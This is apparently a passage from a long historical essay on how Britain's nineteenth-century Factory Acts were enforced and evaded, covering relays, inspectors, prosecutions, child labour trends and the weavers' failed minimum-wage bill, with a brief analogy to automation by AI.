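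The idea of regular inspection came partly from manufacturers. Some of them told the royal commission of 1833 that only officers who inspected the mills regularly could enforce the law, and the commissioners noticed that most of them wanted to bring other mills' hours down to their own. The manufacturers asked for officers who lived locally, but the commissioners chose travelling inspectors because they would cost less. This may also have been the better choice, because local owners would probably have found it easier to influence a resident officer.

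### The inspectors of 1833

The Act of 1833 created four inspectors for the whole United Kingdom. They could enter any textile mill whenever it was working, day or night, and question anyone there on oath. They could make rules that bound all mill owners, and order owners to keep registers of the children they employed and the hours those children worked. They could also try cases themselves, with the powers of a magistrate. The fine for an offence ran from £1 to £20, though the court could waive it.

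A child young enough to be protected by the Act could work only with a certificate from a surgeon or physician. England did not begin civil registration of births until 1837, so the doctor certified that the child had "the ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. An inspector or magistrate had to countersign the certificate within three months. Older children needed a certificate of age to work more than nine hours.

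Parents and mill owners soon found ways round this. Cow-doctors and dentists signed certificates. Many qualified surgeons depended on mill owners and operatives for their living and passed almost any child. Families sent an older child to the doctor and a younger one to the mill, so a single certificate might be used for a hundred children. One boy in Glasgow went from doctor to doctor and sold the certificates he collected for a shilling or two each.

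Robert Rickards, the first inspector for Manchester, named the only surgeons whose certificates he would accept. The home secretary objected at first but later gave way, and the other inspectors copied the arrangement. Rickards also had his surgeons keep duplicates of the certificates and visit the mills from time to time to check these against the children at work.

The limit on children's hours was harder to enforce than the twelve-hour day for young persons. Leonard Horner told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that people could tell a mill was working late by its lighted windows, and that competing manufacturers watched one another. But neighbours could not see from outside whether a particular child had worked eight hours or eleven. Horner thought that about nine-tenths of mills were obeying the twelve-hour limit by then. He was judging a law he enforced himself, but he was frank about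 its failures elsewhere.

The four inspectors could not visit every mill, so the home secretary appointed assistants called superintendents. Until 1844 the law let the superintendents into a mill's counting-house and schoolroom but not into the rooms where people were working.

*Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020), a study of Horner and his office, shows how large the job was. After Horner moved from Scotland to the Lancashire district in 1836, he inspected 596 mills in five weeks and began prosecutions against 114 owners. At the end of that year he had five superintendents, so each official in the district had at least a hundred mills to watch.

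### What Parliament changed in 1844

Horner drafted the Act of 1844, according to Cawood, and many of its sections answer a trick that he or his colleagues had met.

| Rule after 1833 | How mills got round it | Change in 1844 |
|---|---|---|
| Any surgeon could certify a child's age | Unqualified or dependent men signed | Inspectors could appoint the certifying surgeons |
| Children could work their hours at any time in a fifteen-hour day | Irregular hours that no inspector could add up | Half-day work, with school in the other half, or full days on alternate days |
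| Workers could take meals at different times | The manager said that an absent worker was at dinner | Women and young persons had to eat at the same time and leave the workrooms |
| Mills counted each person's hours separately | Staggered starts and breaks | Hours ran from the moment the first child or young person started, by a public clock |
| No limit for women over 18 | Owners sent the under-18s home and kept the women on | Women came under the same limits as young persons |
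| Superintendents could not enter workrooms | They could not see who was working | Sub-inspectors, as Parliament renamed them, could go anywhere in the mill |
| Fourteen days to bring a complaint | Offences lapsed before a case was ready | Two months |

Parliament also took away the inspectors' power to try cases, which had made the rest of their work awkward, and gave their rule-making power to the home secretary. From then on, they depended entirely on magistrates for convictions.

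This was a risk because the magistrates had treated owners leniently. The Act of 1833 had repealed the rule that kept mill owners from hearing factory cases. When Horner prosecuted the Ashworths at Bolton in 1837, the owners sat beside the four magistrates in the courtroom. The court dismissed three charges on technical grounds, convicted on three others and imposed the minimum fine, £3 in all, plus £2 11s in costs. Three years later Horner prosecuted them again and produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted employing a child illegally. The magistrates acquitted the firm and fined the child's father £1.

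Fines of this size hardly mattered to a large firm. In the earlier example of a mill with £6,000 of fixed costs, the owner gained about £1,000 a year, or £3 6s 8d per working day, by running twelve hours instead of ten. Less than two days of that gain would have covered the Ashworths' whole bill of £5 11s. People around Rochdale called the customary fine the "sovereign remedy", after the gold coin worth £1.

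The Act of 1844 raised the fines and required two magistrates to hear each case. It again barred owners and their fathers, sons and brothers from hearing cases, but Parliament could not bar their friends. By 1849 Horner was fighting mainly over the relay system, and that year he complained that the magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions.

### A ten-hour law in a fifteen-hour mill

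Relays began as a lawful way to employ children. Three children working eight hours each could cover the same time as two older ones working twelve, so a mill could keep running without overworking anyone. Under the system that spread after 1847, an owner instead kept the same women and young persons attached to the mill from early morning until night and sent them out in turn.

Parliament had cut the working day of women and young persons to ten hours without changing the period in which they could work those hours, which still ran from 5.30 in the morning to 8.30 at night. The timetable below is invented but follows the rules of the time. The mill stops for breakfast from 8.00 to 8.30 and for dinner from 12.30 to 1.30, so it runs for thirteen and a half hours. The owner divides his women and young persons into four groups.

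| Group | At work | Sent out | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.30–11.30, 1.30–8.30 | 5.30–8.00, 11.30–12.30 | 10 |
| B | 5.30–8.00, 12.00–12.30, 1.30–8.30 | 8.30–12.00 | 10 |
| C | 5.30–8.00, 8.30–12.30, 5.00–8.30 | 1.30–5.00 | 10 |
| D | 5.30–8.00, 8.30–12.30, 1.30–5.00 | 5.00–8.30 | 10 |

Three of the four groups are always at work, except for half an hour before noon. The owner can keep his machines and adult men working all day by hiring a third more helpers than he needs at a time, and on paper nobody works more than ten hours.

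Suppose a girl in group C works until three o'clock instead of leaving at half past one. By closing time she will have worked eleven and a half hours. An inspector who arrives at six in the evening finds her at work, as the timetable says she should be. To prove a breach, he needs evidence of when she started, how long she stayed after dinner and when she finished. His witnesses are the manager, who keeps the time book and can move her to another group the next day, and the girl, who wants to keep her job.

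Real timetables were more complicated than this one. The inspector Thomas Howell described owners moving people around so that a room never held one complete set of workers. The manager of one of Manchester's largest mills told Horner that his firm could defy twenty inspectors if it worked by relays.

The system was hard on workers even when an owner followed it honestly. Group C works ten hours, but those hours are spread over fifteen. In 1850 a correspondent told Ashley about a factory with 335 women and young persons on relays. The managers sent them out whatever the weather, and some lived two miles away, too far to go home and back.

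The inspectors thought that the Act of 1844 already prohibited this, and the government's lawyers agreed. On their reading, the hours of every protected worker ran from the moment the first one started. In the example, everybody's ten hours, plus meals, therefore ended at five o'clock, and groups A, B and C were working illegally every evening.

Sir George Grey, the home secretary, was less firm. Owners had sent him many petitions, and in August 1848 he advised the inspectors not to prosecute for relays unless they had reason to think that someone had actually worked too long, which they could not prove. Horner replied that relays violated both the wording and the purpose of the law, and he and the other English inspectors kept prosecuting. James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland, tolerated relays.

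Many magistrates would not convict. One Lancashire bench dismissed the same kind of case three times, after which every mill in its area could use relays freely. Owners who obeyed the law complained to Horner that they could not compete with those who broke it. By 1849 he had counted 114 mills in his district that employed women and young persons in shifts. Most ran for twelve hours and some for the full thirteen and a half.

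### *Ryder v Mills* and the fixed working day

Horner brought a test case, *Ryder v Mills*, to settle the question. Early in 1850 the Court of Exchequer decided it in the owners' favour. Baron Parke, who gave judgment, said that the court "strongly conjectured" that Parliament had meant to stop relays, but that the words of the Act were not strict enough to do it. Judges narrowly interpreted laws that imposed penalties, and this one specified when the counting of hours began but did not clearly require the hours to be continuous.

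That March, Engels concluded in his article *The Ten Hours' Bill* that the judges had in practice abolished the ten-hour day. He expected any attempt by Ashley to restore it to fail or have only a brief effect, because industry would not put up with the restriction, but this prediction proved wrong within months.

Ashley first tried to fix the faulty clause, but a conference of lawyers decided that no single clause would work. The government instead proposed the fixed working day of the 1850 Act, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. or 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals.

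This solved the problem because the permitted period left no room for relays. Twelve hours less an hour and a half is ten and a half, which was also the most that anyone could work. An owner who sent a woman out in the middle of the day could not make up the lost hours in the evening. An inspector no longer had to add up anybody's hours. If a mill started at six in the morning, finding a woman at her loom at half past six in the evening was enough to establish the offence. Rivals and passers-by could see it too, from the lighted windows Horner had mentioned ten years earlier.

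The change raised the operatives' weekly limit from the 58 hours set by the Act of 1847 to 60, made up of five days of ten and a half hours and a Saturday of seven and a half. In return they got most of Saturday afternoon off and a limit that owners could not easily evade.

Delegates from the short-time committees met at the Cotton Tree Tavern in Manchester on 12 May 1850 to decide whether to accept the compromise. They resolved to press for ten hours within the new fixed day, but to do nothing that might endanger the bill, and to seek the lost hours in a later session. Oastler and some others refused any compromise and thought Ashley had betrayed them. The delegates probably judged better, because an enforceable limit of ten and a half hours protected a girl more than a ten-hour limit that let a mill keep her for fifteen.

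The Act of 1850 left out children under thirteen. Ashley tried to include them and lost, first by thirty votes and then by one, because opponents suspected that he wanted to stop the men from working late. Owners then used children to help the men after the women and young persons had gone home. The inspectors found 3,742 children doing this in 257 mills in 1850. Parliament closed the gap in 1853 by confining children's work to the hours between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m.

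Evasion then shrank to what the inspectors called "nibbling". Some owners started the engine a few minutes before six, stopped it a few minutes late, and trimmed both ends of each meal. Hutchins and Harrison report that a dishonest owner could in this way gain an extra month's work a year. Over 300 working days, that is about 55 minutes a day, or roughly nine minutes at each of the six points where work started or stopped.

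Inspectors found it very hard to prosecute "nibbling", the practice of running the engine for a few extra minutes at mealtimes or at either end of the day. A lookout would warn that an inspector was coming, and someone would stop the engine before he came in. But the 1850 Act had still removed most of the gain from cheating, because before it the mills with the longest relays had run for three and a half hours beyond the legal working day.

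### How Horner's office became independent

Even when an inspector could prove an offence, he had to be willing to prosecute mill owners who had hosted him. The first inspectors routinely stayed and dined with owners and borrowed their carriages. They paid for travel and lodging out of their salaries of £1,000 a year, so this hospitality saved them money. Horner got his post by lobbying Lord Brougham, the lord chancellor. While touring the Gloucestershire mills for the royal commission in 1833, he wrote to his daughter that the children were rosy-cheeked and needed no new laws.

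Cawood argues that what Horner saw in Lancashire changed him. Horner prosecuted the Ashworths, who had a reputation as good employers, when he could have eased himself into local society. Henry Ashworth, who like Horner belonged to the Manchester Statistical Society, had reported that the new inspector was fair and fined even the most respectable firms.

Horner's assistants were a bigger problem, because the home secretary often chose them through patronage. One failed to account promptly for fines he had collected, and another seems to have pocketed some. Daniel Webster, who had already persuaded the home secretary twice to move him to another district, came under Horner in 1839 and lost his post within a year for taking money from mill owners. His replacement did no work and claimed two weeks' wages when he was dismissed.

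Most of the remedies were routine administrative changes. In 1837 Horner forbade his superintendents to accept any share of a fine, the reward that earlier Acts had used to attract informers. In 1844 he persuaded the government to pay the superintendents' travel costs and 12 shillings when they stayed away from home, and later he and his colleagues got them into the state pension scheme. By 1847 the office cost £11,614 a year, more than double the 1834 figure. In the 1850s candidates for junior posts had to pass tests in ten subjects, when most departments required much less.

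Horner also found sources of information that owners did not control. He met the short-time committees on his visits, although Sir James Graham had warned inspectors against it. In 1849 a sub-inspector found nothing wrong at a mill at Earby. After an anonymous tip from a worker that night, he discovered that the owners had hidden under-age children in the latrines. The inspectors' half-yearly reports were public, and *The Times* printed extracts with approval, so a minister could not suppress them unnoticed.

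In 1855 an association of owners, whose president was Henry Ashworth, asked Grey to remove Horner. Grey refused but told Horner to moderate his language. Cawood treats this as an early sign that a civil servant could keep his post when powerful people lobbied against him. But he admits that Grey's reasons are unclear, and only a year earlier hostile engineers and doctors had forced out the public health reformer Edwin Chadwick.

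His account may also give Horner too much credit, since better pay, public reports and press support would have helped any inspector. But Stuart held the same office under the same Acts, and he preferred informal warnings to prosecutions and lobbied ministers to reduce the penalties his colleagues had won. The rules allowed inspectors to be independent but did not ensure it. Within a month of Horner's retirement in 1859, the remaining inspectors met and suggested that factories stop reporting minor accidents, a change Horner had opposed.

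### Whether the prosecutions worked

The inspectors' reports for 1835 showed that one mill owner in eleven had been convicted of an offence, a figure Ashley quoted to the Commons. *Factory Act Legislation*, an older study of the Acts, adds that the share would no doubt have been much larger if local magistrates had been less defiant.

Historians have argued about such numbers since the 1980s. Bartrip and P. T. Fenn studied how the inspectors chose to enforce the law and the constraints they worked under. In 1984 A. E. Peacock described the prosecution of the Acts between 1833 and 1855 as successful. Bartrip challenged that description in *Success or failure?* (1985), while Nardinelli suggested an explanation for the success in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985). Peacock replied in *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985), asking whether the disputants had a hidden consensus.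 Historians have not settled whether the magistrates were biased. Ertürk cites Nardinelli for the view that magistrates were seldom impartial, even when the inspectors did their jobs well.

A high conviction rate is hard to interpret, partly because it can occur under both fair and hostile magistrates. Suppose inspectors in two districts each learn of a hundred offences. The first prosecutes all of them and wins ninety cases, so the courts are fair and owners have reason to worry. The second knows that his magistrates are hostile, so he prosecutes only the twenty strongest cases and wins eighteen. The conviction rate is 90% in both districts, but 82 offences go unpunished in the second.

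A low number of prosecutions is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that mills obeyed the law or that inspectors did little. Bartrip (1983), in *State Intervention in Mid-Nineteenth Century Britain*, goes further and argues that nobody can measure compliance with such laws. Some owners obey a statute merely because it exists, and others would have changed their practices anyway.

The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* includes six cases from between July and October 1862, five in South Wales and Monmouthshire and one in Burnley, that show what a routine prosecution had become. In the five Welsh and Monmouthshire cases, the charge was simply that people had been at work after six in the evening, or after two on a Saturday. The six cases involved 22 workers, but the inspectors withdrew most of the summonses once the owner paid costs, and took only five to a conviction.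 The fines ranged from £1 to £3 and totalled £8, while the costs came to £11 8s 3d.

Judged by conviction rates, this looks weak, and a large firm could still have treated such a sum as a business expense. But most of these owners paid without a long public trial over who had been at dinner and when, because someone had seen their employees working past a fixed hour.

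## What the Acts changed, and the limits on machinery that Parliament refused

In 1835, before the new inspectors began to enforce the Act of 1833, about 56,000 children under thirteen worked in British textile factories. By 1838 the inspectors counted 33,000, and children's share of the workforce had fallen from 15.9% to 7.9%. The economist Clark Nardinelli concluded in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that mills were already replacing children and that the Acts at most sped up the decline. If he is right, Parliament ratified a change that the market was already causing, and the Acts provide little evidence about whether a law can override competition.

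### How far child labour fell, and why

Nardinelli treats the Acts as a tax on child labour. After 1833 an owner who employed a child under thirteen had to deal with certificates and schooling and find a second child to cover the rest of the day, or else risk a fine. Either way the child's work cost him more. How much a tax discourages something depends on how heavy it is, and this one was light. As Tuttle summarises the argument, fines were small and enforcement loose compared with the wages and profits that children brought in. Suppose a child working illegal hours saves a mill £4 a year, and one such child in forty leads to a conviction that costs the owner £2. The expected penalty is a shilling a year for each child, or an eightieth of the saving. (The figures are invented.)

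Nardinelli therefore attributed the long decline to other causes. Steam mills employed a smaller share of children than water mills, the self-acting mule automated more of the spinning, and rising incomes let parents keep their children at home.

None of these explains a fall of 40% in three years. Mills replaced their machines gradually, and self-acting mules only became important in the late 1830s. Some of the fall may have been only on paper, since children with false certificates were recorded as thirteen. The law is still the most likely cause of whatever part was real.

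The longer decline in the share of young workers began before any effective law. Galbi cites a survey of 143 water mills in 1788 in which "children" made up two-thirds of the workers on powered machines. Between 1816–19 and 1835, the share of cotton workers under eighteen fell from 47% to 39% in Manchester, from 58% to 36% in Stockport and from 65% to 47% in Preston. His explanation is that the first mills hired children because hardly any adults knew factory work, and those children then grew up. By the 1830s, a manager in a large cotton town could hire experienced adults whenever he needed them.

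Galbi tested this with 1838 data from 63 English towns. Mills employed fewer children per man where the local cotton industry was bigger. The growth of the local industry accounts for about 40% of the fall in the ratio of children to men in Manchester between 1818–19 and 1838, and for about half in Stockport. Once he allowed for the size of the industry, he found little sign that steam power mattered, which counts against Nardinelli's argument. But the inspectors had started work before 1838, so the Act may explain some of the rest of the fall.

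Rising incomes are also a doubtful explanation for these early years. MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a summary of research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, reports that real wages in Britain stayed largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s.

Research by You and Tertzakian suggests that the number of children working in textiles did not fall for long. They looked in the 1851 census for children named in the age certificates and school registers of Quarry Bank and of the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire, and found that about a third were not recorded as factory workers. Correcting the cotton figures alone gives 58,000 children under thirteen in textiles in 1851. If the same share went unrecorded in the other textile trades, there were 72,000. Both totals are higher than the 56,000 of 1835.

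This undermines the idea of a steady decline up to mid-century, but it can't show what happened between 1835 and 1838. The Strutt workforce records start in 1838, when 17.9% of workers were children, rising to 22% by 1841. By 1851 the trade had grown and Parliament had let eight-year-olds back into the mills. Both firms were also unusually large, so they could run a school and organise shifts of children more cheaply than a small mill could.

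A count of child workers also leaves out their hours, which were much of what the law regulated. If the 56,000 children of 1835 worked twelve hours a day, they worked 672,000 hours a day in total. In 1851 a half-timer, a child who split the day between mill and school, worked six and a half hours. At that rate 72,000 half-timers, the estimate least favourable to the Acts, would have worked 468,000 hours a day, 30% less than the 1835 total.

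In Nardinelli's terms, the children and their parents paid some of the tax. Quarry Bank gave its half-timers 1s 3d a week, half its lowest full-time wage. Half-timers worked up to 39 hours a week and full-time beginners worked 60, so a half-timer who worked all 39 earned about a quarter less per hour. A beginner of thirteen was probably more useful than a child of nine, but the low wage would have offset some of the cost of schooling and paperwork.

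The economist S. J. Chapman's figures, which Tuttle reprints, are awkward for everybody. Children under thirteen fell from 13.4% of operatives in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838 and were still at 4.6% in 1850, but by 1869 they had climbed to 10.4%. Better machinery and higher incomes should have pushed the share down in those years. Nardinelli suggests that mills took on more children to make up for the hours they lost under the half-time system, which would make the rise an effect of the law, though hardly the intended one. (The Strutt mills went the other way, and their sharpest fall came after 1860.)

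Child employment rose especially sharply in 1874. That year's Act raised the minimum age but exempted children who had started before 1875, and many families sent their children to work early to qualify for the exemption. They must have expected the Act to be enforced.

The historian Jane Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, objects more to Nardinelli's method than to his figures. His model assumes that each family chooses what suits it best, which leads him to present child labour as a sensible response to industrialisation. Humphries questions how realistically this describes the decisions that sent young children into appalling workplaces. In her own study of working-class autobiographies, she found that child labour intensified between the 1790s and the 1850s.

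Her objection matters because families in the trap Mill described might each have chosen sensibly and still have welcomed a law that stopped all of them from sending their children to work. Even if Nardinelli is right about what reduced child labour, he could be wrong to conclude that families were choosing freely.

### A cleaner test in the American states

Each British Act applied to a whole trade at once, so no similar mills were left outside the law for comparison. American states passed their child labour laws at different times. Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, used these differences in timing to study minimum ages for factory work, with data from the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910.

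Her method simultaneously compares the periods before and after a law, states with and without one, and children just below and just above the age limit. In this invented example, one of two states bans factory work for children under fourteen.

| Share of children at work | Age 13, before | Age 13, after | Age 14, before | Age 14, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that passes the law | 20% | 12% | 30% | 24% |
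| State that does not | 20% | 14% | 30% | 25% |

In the first state, work falls by 8 points among thirteen-year-olds and by 6 points among fourteen-year-olds, whom the law does not cover, so the younger group's fall is 2 points larger. In the second state, which has no law, the younger group's fall is also larger, by 1 point. That leaves 1 point of the original 8 that can be attributed to the law.

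According to the economic historian Robert Whaples, Moehling found that fewer thirteen-year-olds worked after a state set a minimum working age of fourteen, but that the same was true of thirteen-year-olds not covered by any limit. She concluded that the laws contributed little to the long decline in child labour. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an occupation fell by over 75% between 1880 and 1930. Whaples adds that states may have passed these laws because child labour was already falling there.

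The method can miss an effect, though. If employers became wary of hiring anybody who looked too young, fourteen-year-olds would also lose jobs, and the calculation would count their losses as part of the general trend.

Moehling's data also stop early. Manacorda (2003), in *Child Labor and the Labor Supply of Other Household Members*, points out that Moehling found a stronger effect after 1900 than before, and that states enforced their laws more strictly in the 1910s than ever before. Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, used complete population counts from 1880 to 1930 instead of the usual census samples. They found large effects, especially in the biggest cities and among the children of immigrants and of textile and other factory workers. Lleras-Muney, in *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, estimated that one more year of legally required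 schooling raised educational attainment by about 5%.

Enforcement probably explains part of the disagreement. Between 1910 and 1930, states that required parents to register births had significantly less under-age work than states that did not. Birth records would have made it easier for factory inspectors to detect forged age certificates.

To measure the laws' economic cost, the economist Juan Manuel Puerta compared industries by the share of children they employed in 1900, since a child labour law should hurt only those that relied on children. In a column for VoxEU, he reports that the laws cut yearly growth by up to 2% in the most dependent industries and by 0.1% in the average one. A law that merely ratified existing practice would not have slowed growth in the industries that relied most on children. Puerta adds that such concentrated costs give a few industries a strong reason to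 lobby for exemptions.

### Shorter hours, better methods and other trades

The effect of the ten-hour day on adults is harder to isolate. By 1850 the legal week for women and young persons had fallen from 69 hours to 60, so a mill needed 15% more output an hour to make as much as before. Gardner's weavers at Preston had raised their hourly output by about 11% when he cut an hour from their day. The government inquiry of 1873 found that machines ran faster and each operative tended more of them, which suggests that other mills also made up lost output, partly by working people harder.

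The ruin that Senior and others predicted did not arrive, and around 1860 Lancashire mill owners were desperate for more workers. But free trade and better machinery came in the same years as the shorter day, so nobody knows how much yarn the mills would have spun without the Act. The Act's effect on wages is hard to isolate for the same reason. An operative on piece rates could earn as much in 60 hours as in 69 if the machine ran faster, but it might have run faster without the Act.

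Sidney Webb thought the limits had encouraged better methods. In his preface to Hutchins and Harrison's history, he describes the law as fencing off "the downward way" of competing and leaving only "the upward way".

Webb also argued that trades outside the rules could be parasitic, meaning that other people bore part of their costs. Suppose a London shirtmaker pays a woman 6 shillings a week when it costs 9 to keep her fed, housed and healthy. Her family, charity or the poor rates supply the other 3 shillings, or her health fails and the employer replaces her. This keeps his shirts cheap, and the profits attract capital that would otherwise go to better-run trades. On this account, a law that covers only some industries subsidises the rest, which is a reason to keep extending it.

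The mechanism is plausible, but Webb's evidence for it is a comparison between cotton spinning and London needlework. Cotton was spun in large, engine-driven factories, while needlework used much cheap hand labour, some of it in the workers' own homes, so the trades differed in much more than regulation. Efficient industries may also find rules easier to accept. By 1851 no child worked in the throstle-spinning rooms at Quarry Bank, which You and Tertzakian attribute to a more experienced workforce and improved machines that broke fewer threads. They don't mention the law. The mill still employed children in winding, carding and mule spinning.

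Parliament extended the Acts slowly. It began with trades close to textiles, adding print works in 1845 and bleaching, dyeing and lace by 1861. A royal commission had exposed the condition of children in many other industries in the early 1840s, but apart from mines, Parliament did not regulate these until a second commission led to the Acts of 1864 and 1867. Children in potteries therefore waited about twenty years for protection. Webb thought the nineteenth-century Commons would only have accepted dealing with one proven evil at a time.

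The limits on hours also constrained the new trades less. Men made up 66% of the workers in non-textile factories in the 1870s, compared with 23% in textile mills in 1838. After the women and boys had left for the day, an ironworks could keep running much more easily than a spinning mill could.

### The hand-loom weavers' bill

John Fielden, who carried the Ten Hours Act through Parliament, also tried to help hand-loom weavers, who made cloth at home or in small workshops. No factory law covered them. According to History of Information, there were about 400,000 hand-loom weavers before power looms became common. MIT's summary says they earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25% less by 1820. An 1827 parliamentary report, reprinted as the Select Committee on Emigration's *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry* (2017), described the move to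 power looms as gradual but certain.

One weaver told a committee that he had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797, enough to buy 281 pounds of flour. In 1834 he worked two hours a day longer and earned 5s 6d, which bought 81 pounds. Machinery was one cause of the fall. Another, as members of Parliament pointed out, was that a loom was cheap and plain weaving easy to learn, so people with no other work crowded into the trade.

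The weavers asked for local boards to set minimum rates of pay. Hansard records that in March 1834 Colonel Torrens presented petitions from Bolton suggesting such boards, one signed by 10,000 people and another by 45 manufacturers. Another member explained the manufacturers' motive, which was that respectable firms were losing money on their stock whenever an unscrupulous rival cut wages and undersold them. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, a witness had said in 1808 that most of Blackburn's smaller manufacturers supported a minimum wage.

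In 1835 a select committee recommended a weavers' bill that dealt only with wages. Only 25 of the committee's 67 members attended the decisive meeting, and they divided 15 to 10. Some of them wanted to go further than the bill. Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* reports that the member for Falkirk would have taxed machinery until hand labour was as cheap or cheaper. The sawyers of Rochdale petitioned for a similar tax on steam sawmills.

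John Bowring, a free trader with many weavers in his constituency, thought that a minimum wage without a tax on machines would be worse than useless. In an example with invented prices, a piece of cloth costs 6 shillings to weave by hand and 5 by power loom. If a board raises the hand-weaver's rate to 8 shillings, the merchant's saving from switching to the power loom rises from 1 shilling to 3. Bowring told the Commons that the members who would have taxed machines were at least consistent, because a minimum wage alone would give "a new premium to the power-loom".

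He also doubted that anyone could enforce a minimum rate. A starving weaver would take 9 shillings when the legal rate was 10, and cloth varied so much in length, breadth and quality that an employer could always evade the table of prices. Manufacturers in Coventry had agreed on such a table but, according to one witness, had not kept to it for even a week.

The government refused to let the bill be introduced. Charles Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, said that it would rob the poor of the fruits of their industry and that Parliament should end the "delusion" quickly. Fielden tried again in December 1837. He reported that 3,274 people in 876 Manchester weaving families had three halfpence per person per day for food and clothing after paying for rent, fuel, soap and candles. Nobody denied the distress, but Charles Hindley, who had helped lead the campaign for a ten-hour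 day, said that fixed wages would stop manufacturers giving out any work in bad times. Hansard also records his view that it was impossible "at this time of day" to go back on machinery. A royal commission investigated the weavers' condition until 1841, and Parliament gave them neither a minimum wage nor a tax on power looms.

### Why Parliament limited hours but not machines

The weavers had much of what the ten-hours movement had. Their suffering was beyond dispute, over 112,000 people had petitioned for them, a select committee had taken their side, and some employers wanted protection from competitors. A competitive trap and a sympathetic coalition were evidently not enough to persuade Parliament.

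Opponents called both the factory limits and the weavers' bill an attack on the freedom to work. In a debate on the ten-hour day, according to Hansard, one member called it a "most grievous tyranny" over people who had only their labour to sell. The factory reformers could reply that a child of ten was not a free agent, and could rely on limits for children to shorten the men's day too, since the engine stopped for everyone. The supporters of the weavers' bill could not make that argument, because the bill openly set the price of grown men's labour.

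Difficulty of enforcement explains the failure of the wage boards better than the failure of a machine tax. Weavers worked in homes across almost every county, but power looms stood in factories, where an official could have counted them. In the early 1830s and again in the 1850s, factory reformers wanted an even simpler rule that would stop the engine at a fixed hour, after which a smoking chimney would have given an offender away. Parliament never agreed, and in 1853 it regulated children's hours instead, probably because a limit on the engine would have restricted grown men and their employers too openly.

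The proposals would also have had very different costs. A ten-hour day might take a quarter of an owner's profit, but he kept his machines and his rivals bore the same loss. A tax high enough to save the hand weavers would have had to cancel the power loom's whole advantage. Sir Eardley Wilmot, who supported the weavers, said that machines made goods at a third of the hand weavers' rate. If so, a piece that cost 2 shillings to weave by machine cost 6 by hand, and the tax would have had to be 4 shillings, twice the cost of weaving the piece by machine. The tax would also have had to rise with every improvement to the loom.

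The hand-loom weavers also had less power over employers, because power looms could keep running if they all stopped work, whereas spinning mules could not run without their piecers.

Parliament did accept some restrictions on machinery. The Act of 1844 made owners fence dangerous parts. Manufacturers organised against the rules on shafts and won a looser law in 1856, but the principle of compulsory fencing survived. Parliament also eventually allowed wage boards in four badly paid industries, through the Trade Boards Act of 1909, but it never taxed better machines to preserve the work they replaced.

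A law that reserved work for people when AI could do it more cheaply would be in the same position as the tax on power looms. If an insurer had to keep clerks to assess claims, the law would have to outweigh the full saving from automation, which would grow with each better model, and the AI system could keep running after the clerks went home. A rule that only a person may refuse a claim is more like requiring a fence around a shaft, because the insurer can still automate most of the work. But once the automated work costs almost nothing, that person's time becomes the main cost left to cut.

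## How hours and child-labour laws dealt with competition from other states and countries

Every limit Parliament accepted applied only to British mills. A ten-hour day cost mills in Manchester and Stockport about the same, but a spinner in France or Massachusetts could run his machines for as long as he liked and sell yarn to the same customers. Opponents of the ten-hour day, including Holland Hoole, raised this point repeatedly.

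### Britain's lead in cotton

Britain could risk regulating factory work because its cotton industry was far ahead of its foreign competitors. *The Industrial Revolution* puts Britain's raw cotton supply at about 4.8 million lb a year in the early 1770s, 56 million in 1800 and 136 million in 1810, before war cut it to 51 million in 1813. By 1844, according to figures Peel gave the Commons, textiles made up about four-fifths of the country's main exports. But Lancashire relied heavily on foreign customers, so it had a lot to lose if they went elsewhere.

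How much trade Britain would lose by shortening hours depended on the gap between British and foreign costs, which Cowell had found to be considerable. Suppose, using invented prices, that a Lancashire mill can deliver a pound of yarn for 11 pence and its nearest foreign rival can deliver it for 12. Kenworthy thought a ten-hour day would add three-eighths of a penny, so the Lancashire mill would still be five-eighths of a penny cheaper. If the rival could deliver the yarn for 11¼ pence, the same law would make the Lancashire mill more expensive, and it would lose the sale.

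Parliament had tried to stop rivals from catching up by restricting exports of textile machinery and tools. It passed a series of Acts against these exports between 1695 and 1786, and a ban remained until 1843. These laws did not keep the technology in Britain. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship with the Strutts in Derbyshire, left for America in 1789 and rebuilt their spinning machinery in Rhode Island largely from memory.

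The ban on exporting machinery may have given British mills some protection from foreign competition under the twelve-hour limit of 1833, but it can't explain how they stayed competitive under the ten-hour day. Parliament lifted the ban four years before the Act of 1847, so foreign mills could already buy the best English machines when English spinners' hours were cut. Lancashire still kept its customers. Its advantage must have rested mostly on things that rivals could not buy and ship, such as experienced workers.

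### Competition between American states

No American state had a comparable lead over the others. Massachusetts limited women and minors in factories to ten hours a day in 1874, while southern states let their mills run longer. Mills in both places sold cloth to the same customers, with no customs barrier between the states.

Congress tried to set national minimum standards for child labour with the Keating-Owen Act of 1916. The Constitution left factory conditions mainly to the states, so Congress used its power over trade between them. The Act barred a factory from shipping goods to another state or abroad if in the previous thirty days it had employed children under 14, or had employed children aged 14 or 15 for more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week or at night. The minimum age for mines and quarries was 16. The ban covered everything a factory made, so inspectors did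 not have to work out which goods a child had handled.

A father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to block the Act. The government argued, as summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), that legislatures had repealed or repeatedly postponed good child-labour laws because local manufacturers claimed they could not compete with a neighbouring state. This was the lone mill owner's complaint applied to whole states. If Massachusetts had refused child-made goods at its border, its mills would still have had to compete with them in Chicago and in export markets.

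The same lawyers doubted that child labour was cheaper, but argued that this hardly mattered because manufacturers believed it was and legislators gave way to them. A state might therefore hold back from a reform that would have cost its mills very little, much as other mill owners ignored Robert Owen's results at New Lanark.

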